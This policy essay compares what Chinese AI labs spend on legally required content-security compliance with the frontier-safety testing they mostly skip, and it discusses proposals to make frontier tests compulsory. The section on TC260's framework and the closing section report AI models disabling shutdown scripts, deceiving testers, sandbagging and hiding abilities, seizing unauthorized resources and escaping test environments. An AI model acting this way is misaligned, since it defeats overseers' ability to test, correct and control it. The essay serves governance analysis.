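Chinese labs already pay for one kind of safety work, content security, because they can't legally offer a chatbot to the Chinese public without it. The Cyberspace Administration of China requires it of rich and poor labs alike. If labs that do almost no frontier-safety work still meet this requirement, lack of money is a less convincing explanation for that omission.

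### What a chatbot must pass before launch

China's main rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures of August 2023, cover public services that could shape opinion or mobilize people, including any popular chatbot. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the provider must register its model with the regulator and pass a security assessment before release.

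The details are in *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025 and lists 31 risks. Eight concern politics and public order, including subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography, and nine are forms of discrimination. The rest are commercial violations, violations of people's rights, and wrong or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

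| What the lab prepares or checks | Minimum size | Pass mark | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of banned keywords | 10,000 | None | Weekly |
| Questions that test the model's answers | 2,000 | 90% acceptable | Monthly |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 95% refused | Monthly |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | See below | Monthly |
| Training data checked by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data | 96% acceptable | None |
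| Training data checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable | None |

The 95% figure comes from Tech Jacks Solutions, a vendor whose guide to the standard says assessors use 300 of the refusal questions and 1,000 of the general ones. A model could therefore pass with 15 wrong answers on the first test and 100 on the second. The questions a model should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, so that a lab can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything about China.

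After launch, the lab must monitor what users type, employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service, and reassess the model after important updates. The standard is officially a recommendation, but Tech Jacks Solutions notes that such standards become obligations in practice when regulators cite them. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Baidu and Alibaba Cloud helped draft this standard.

CSET, a Georgetown University research center that translated *Cybersecurity Technology*, doubts that the regulator can enforce the document's stricter measures when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so often.

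### What the compulsory work costs

Zhipu and MiniMax don't report the cost of content security in their accounts, so the estimate below is based on the tasks in the standard. It is for a start-up that spends $200 million a year on serving its models, about as much as MiniMax does. It assumes that engineers cost $290,000 a year each and other staff $146,000, which is Zhipu's average pay.

| Task | Assumption | Cost in the first year |
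|---|---|---|
| Preparing for the first assessment | 300 working days | $0.2 million |
| Updating keywords and questions, repeating tests | 3 people | $0.4 million |
| Monitoring the service day and night | 5 people, one on duty at a time | $0.7 million |
| Building filters and training the model to refuse | 4 engineers | $1.2 million |
| Running the filters | 1% of serving costs | $2.0 million |
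| **Total** | **About 13 people** | **$4.5 million** |

The 300-day estimate is made up of 150 days for writing 3,000 questions at 20 a day, 50 for compiling the keywords at 200 a day, and 100 for checking data, judging answers and doing paperwork.

This is a rough estimate. Keyword matching takes almost no computing, so a lab that relied on it alone would spend about $2.5 million. If the lab ran a second model on every conversation and this added 5% to its serving costs, the total would be about $12.5 million. The staff numbers are also guesses, because the standard sets the size of the question banks but not of the team. They are plausible given that 20 people wrote about 2,400 safety questions for DeepSeek's first large model, though they may have worked on it only part-time. ByteDance must need far more monitoring staff for an app as popular as Doubao.

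The safety work that Chinese law requires probably costs a start-up roughly $4 million a year, about as much as a basic frontier-safety program. Each is less than 1% of what Zhipu or MiniMax spends on research.

DeepSeek shows how the two kinds of work can differ at one lab. It released V3.2 a month after the standard took effect. If it followed the standard when it moved its public chatbot to V3.2, its staff asked the model thousands of questions and judged the answers. But the model's system card mentioned no safety tests.

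### Frontier risks in official guidance

The Chinese government knows about frontier risks. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that take system permissions and outside resources without authorization, deceive their testers, hide their abilities and refuse instructions. It cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment into real systems to raise their scores. TC260 also warns that AI may improve itself faster than people can foresee or control. It adds that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that the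 developer can't repair every copy.

The framework does not oblige labs to run any tests. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), calls it guidance rather than compulsory law. He says regulators can judge companies against it when supervising them, and that following it may win a company users' trust. It therefore puts some pressure on labs, but much less than a rule that can keep a product off the market.

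Binding law has moved more slowly. Zhang and colleagues find that China's existing requirements mainly address content and security harms, not catastrophes. The Cybersecurity Law gained a clause on AI in October 2025, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* says it created no new binding obligations for developers. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* (July 2026) says the government doesn't seem to monitor new models for hacking or biological abilities, and that Moonshot released Kimi K3 apparently without close scrutiny.

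Officials may consider other dangers more urgent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of human-level AI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it thought the risk unlikely in the near term. The same think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

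### The December 2024 commitments

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024. They promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards, including by red-teaming, and fix the problems they found.

*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares these commitments with those Zhipu and Western labs made in Seoul. The wording is often similar, and the Chinese text has more on data security and open-source models. But the companies in Seoul promised to set red lines, or dangers at which they would have to act, and the Chinese commitments have none. Without red lines, a lab could fulfil its promise to assess a model by running the content tests that the law already required.

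The commitments had more official weight than a private pledge. A state-guided industry alliance organized them, and Singer points out that the alliance's earlier pledges, in 2019 and 2020, became the basis for regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company might therefore have signed to influence the next rules or to prepare for them.

Little changed at first. DeepSeek released R1 without safety results a month after signing. Signatories had also promised to be open about what their models can do, but SemiAnalysis's count of releases shows that the labs rarely published safety results of any kind. In July 2025 the organizers added a promise to strengthen the assessment of misuse risks "in frontier fields", and five more companies signed. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication without publishing the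 results.

### Legal duty as the explanation

The contrast suggests that legal requirements determine which safety work gets done. Labs can find a few million dollars a year when they would otherwise lose the Chinese market, but they often don't spend a similar sum on tests that nobody requires. In the model of how a lab divides its chips, the law makes the first block of content security work worth more than almost any other use, so even a poor lab does it.

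In ChinaTalk's early test of Chinese chatbots, Alibaba's Qwen answered differently depending on where it was hosted. Asked whether the government should punish people for mocking national leaders, the version on Hugging Face called such mockery a fundamental freedom, while the version on a platform inside China said it depended on the political system. Alibaba had the same budget in both cases, and the stricter answer appeared where the Chinese regulator had authority. The evidence is limited because Qwen sometimes changed its answers when the testers repeated a question, and DeepSeek's model followed the official line on both platforms.

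The national standard covers terrorism and violence as well as subversion, yet chatbots from Alibaba and DeepSeek gave the China Media Project instructions for making weapons in late 2025. If those few trials are typical, labs do the safety work they expect the regulator to check, and they expect it to check politics more carefully than weapons.

Labs also do safety work that no law requires. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing for dangerous capabilities well before January 2026, when California's SB 53 began requiring large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. In China, Zhipu delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek adopted a risk policy, though no law required either step. They may have acted partly because they expected such a law. ChinaTalk notes that by July 2026 Chinese regulators were reportedly considering limits on foreign access to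 the country's best models. A lab that can show its own safeguards has a better case against such limits.

### Whether compulsory work crowds out voluntary work

The scarcity explanation is compatible with all of this if compulsory work uses up the money and people that voluntary work would need. A lab with one small safety team will first do the work it needs to stay in business. Zhipu's small safety center, which concentrates on immediate product safety, may be an example.

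This reply is strongest for labs with few staff or small budgets. At DeepSeek's size in early 2025, 13 people on content security would have been at least 6.5% of the staff, and seven more for frontier safety would have brought the total to at least 10%. The staff in the estimate cost about $2.5 million, which is 0.4% of a $600 million research budget but 4% of a $60 million one.

It is much weaker for the tech giants, whose profits are far larger than the cost of both kinds of work. The two also need different specialists, so a lab would not get a biology test by taking someone off content work.

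Compulsory safety work can even make voluntary work cheaper, because a lab can reuse its question bank, the software that runs it and its procedure for judging answers in other tests. If a lab has these tools and still doesn't use them to test for frontier risks, its compulsory content work is probably not what is stopping it.

A change in the compulsory workload would show which effect is larger, and China's new rules for AI companions may provide one. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the final version bans virtual partners for minors and requires parents' consent for children under 14. *regulation of ai*, a post on a University of Cologne blog, describes a security assessment that companies must complete when they launch such a service, make major technical changes to it, or reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly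 users. MiniMax sells chat apps to consumers, so the rules may give it more compulsory work than Moonshot. If compulsory work crowds out the rest, MiniMax's frontier-safety effort should fall behind Moonshot's. The comparison would need staff numbers, because MiniMax has published so little frontier-safety work that a decline would be hard to see.

A fall in compliance costs would be easier to interpret than a rise. Suppose better automatic filters let a lab halve its monitoring team. If compliance spending had been crowding out frontier safety work, some of the savings should go to that work. If the lab spends all the savings on training, its managers didn't want the frontier work enough to pay for it.

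A law that made frontier tests compulsory would provide the clearest evidence. If legal duty determines which safety work labs do, they would soon run the tests and keep up their other safety work. If they have no people or money to spare, they would delay launches, release fewer models or do their content tests less thoroughly.

### Proposals to make frontier tests compulsory

Zhang and colleagues propose a law under which Chinese regulators would require evaluations for catastrophic risk. Every frontier developer would also have to maintain a safety framework that states in advance which test results would trigger stronger precautions.

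The proposal follows the four phases of China's existing emergency system: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery. Writing the safety framework would belong to the first phase and regular testing to the second. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 already lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, so officials would not need to create a new category. Labs already register models and submit assessments before launch, and regulators could add frontier tests to that process.

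Labs also have a Chinese template, a voluntary framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. Its "yellow lines" are early warnings that call for more protection and oversight, and its "red lines" can stop a model's development or release. The framework covers hacking, biological threats and loss of control, and names specific tests for biology.

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for binding Chinese rules at least as strong as California's. It says such rules would be a cheap way to make a catastrophe less likely and would make China's appeals for international cooperation more credible. The low cost of basic testing supports the first point. A legal requirement would also mean that a lab waiting for its test results would no longer lose customers to Chinese rivals that skip testing, though it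 could still lose them to foreign labs.

China's leaders have moved some way towards the idea. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for laws, technical monitoring and early warning to prevent loss of control over AI, as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records. But China has no general AI law that could contain such a requirement. Scholars have drafted several. One drafter, Zhang Linghan, argues in essays summarized in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* that China is turning towards updating many existing laws instead of rushing to pass a single new one.

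The content standard would be a poor model for the tests themselves. The regulator may be satisfied if 90% of a chatbot's answers are acceptable, but even one working recipe for a biological weapon is too many. A model might also hide its abilities during the test, as TC260 warns. Regulators would need testers who can examine how a model reached its score, and that capacity is still limited. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology center, said that China still lacks regular professional testing even of models' guardrails.

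The same article describes a system that combines companies' own assessments with outside checks and spot checks by regulators. Independent checks would be especially important because the labs have most of the expertise. One of ChinaTalk's writers warns that everyone with the technical knowledge to brief the government also has a stake in the AI race. If DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax help write the frontier tests, as they helped write the content standard, they will have a reason to choose tests their own models can pass.
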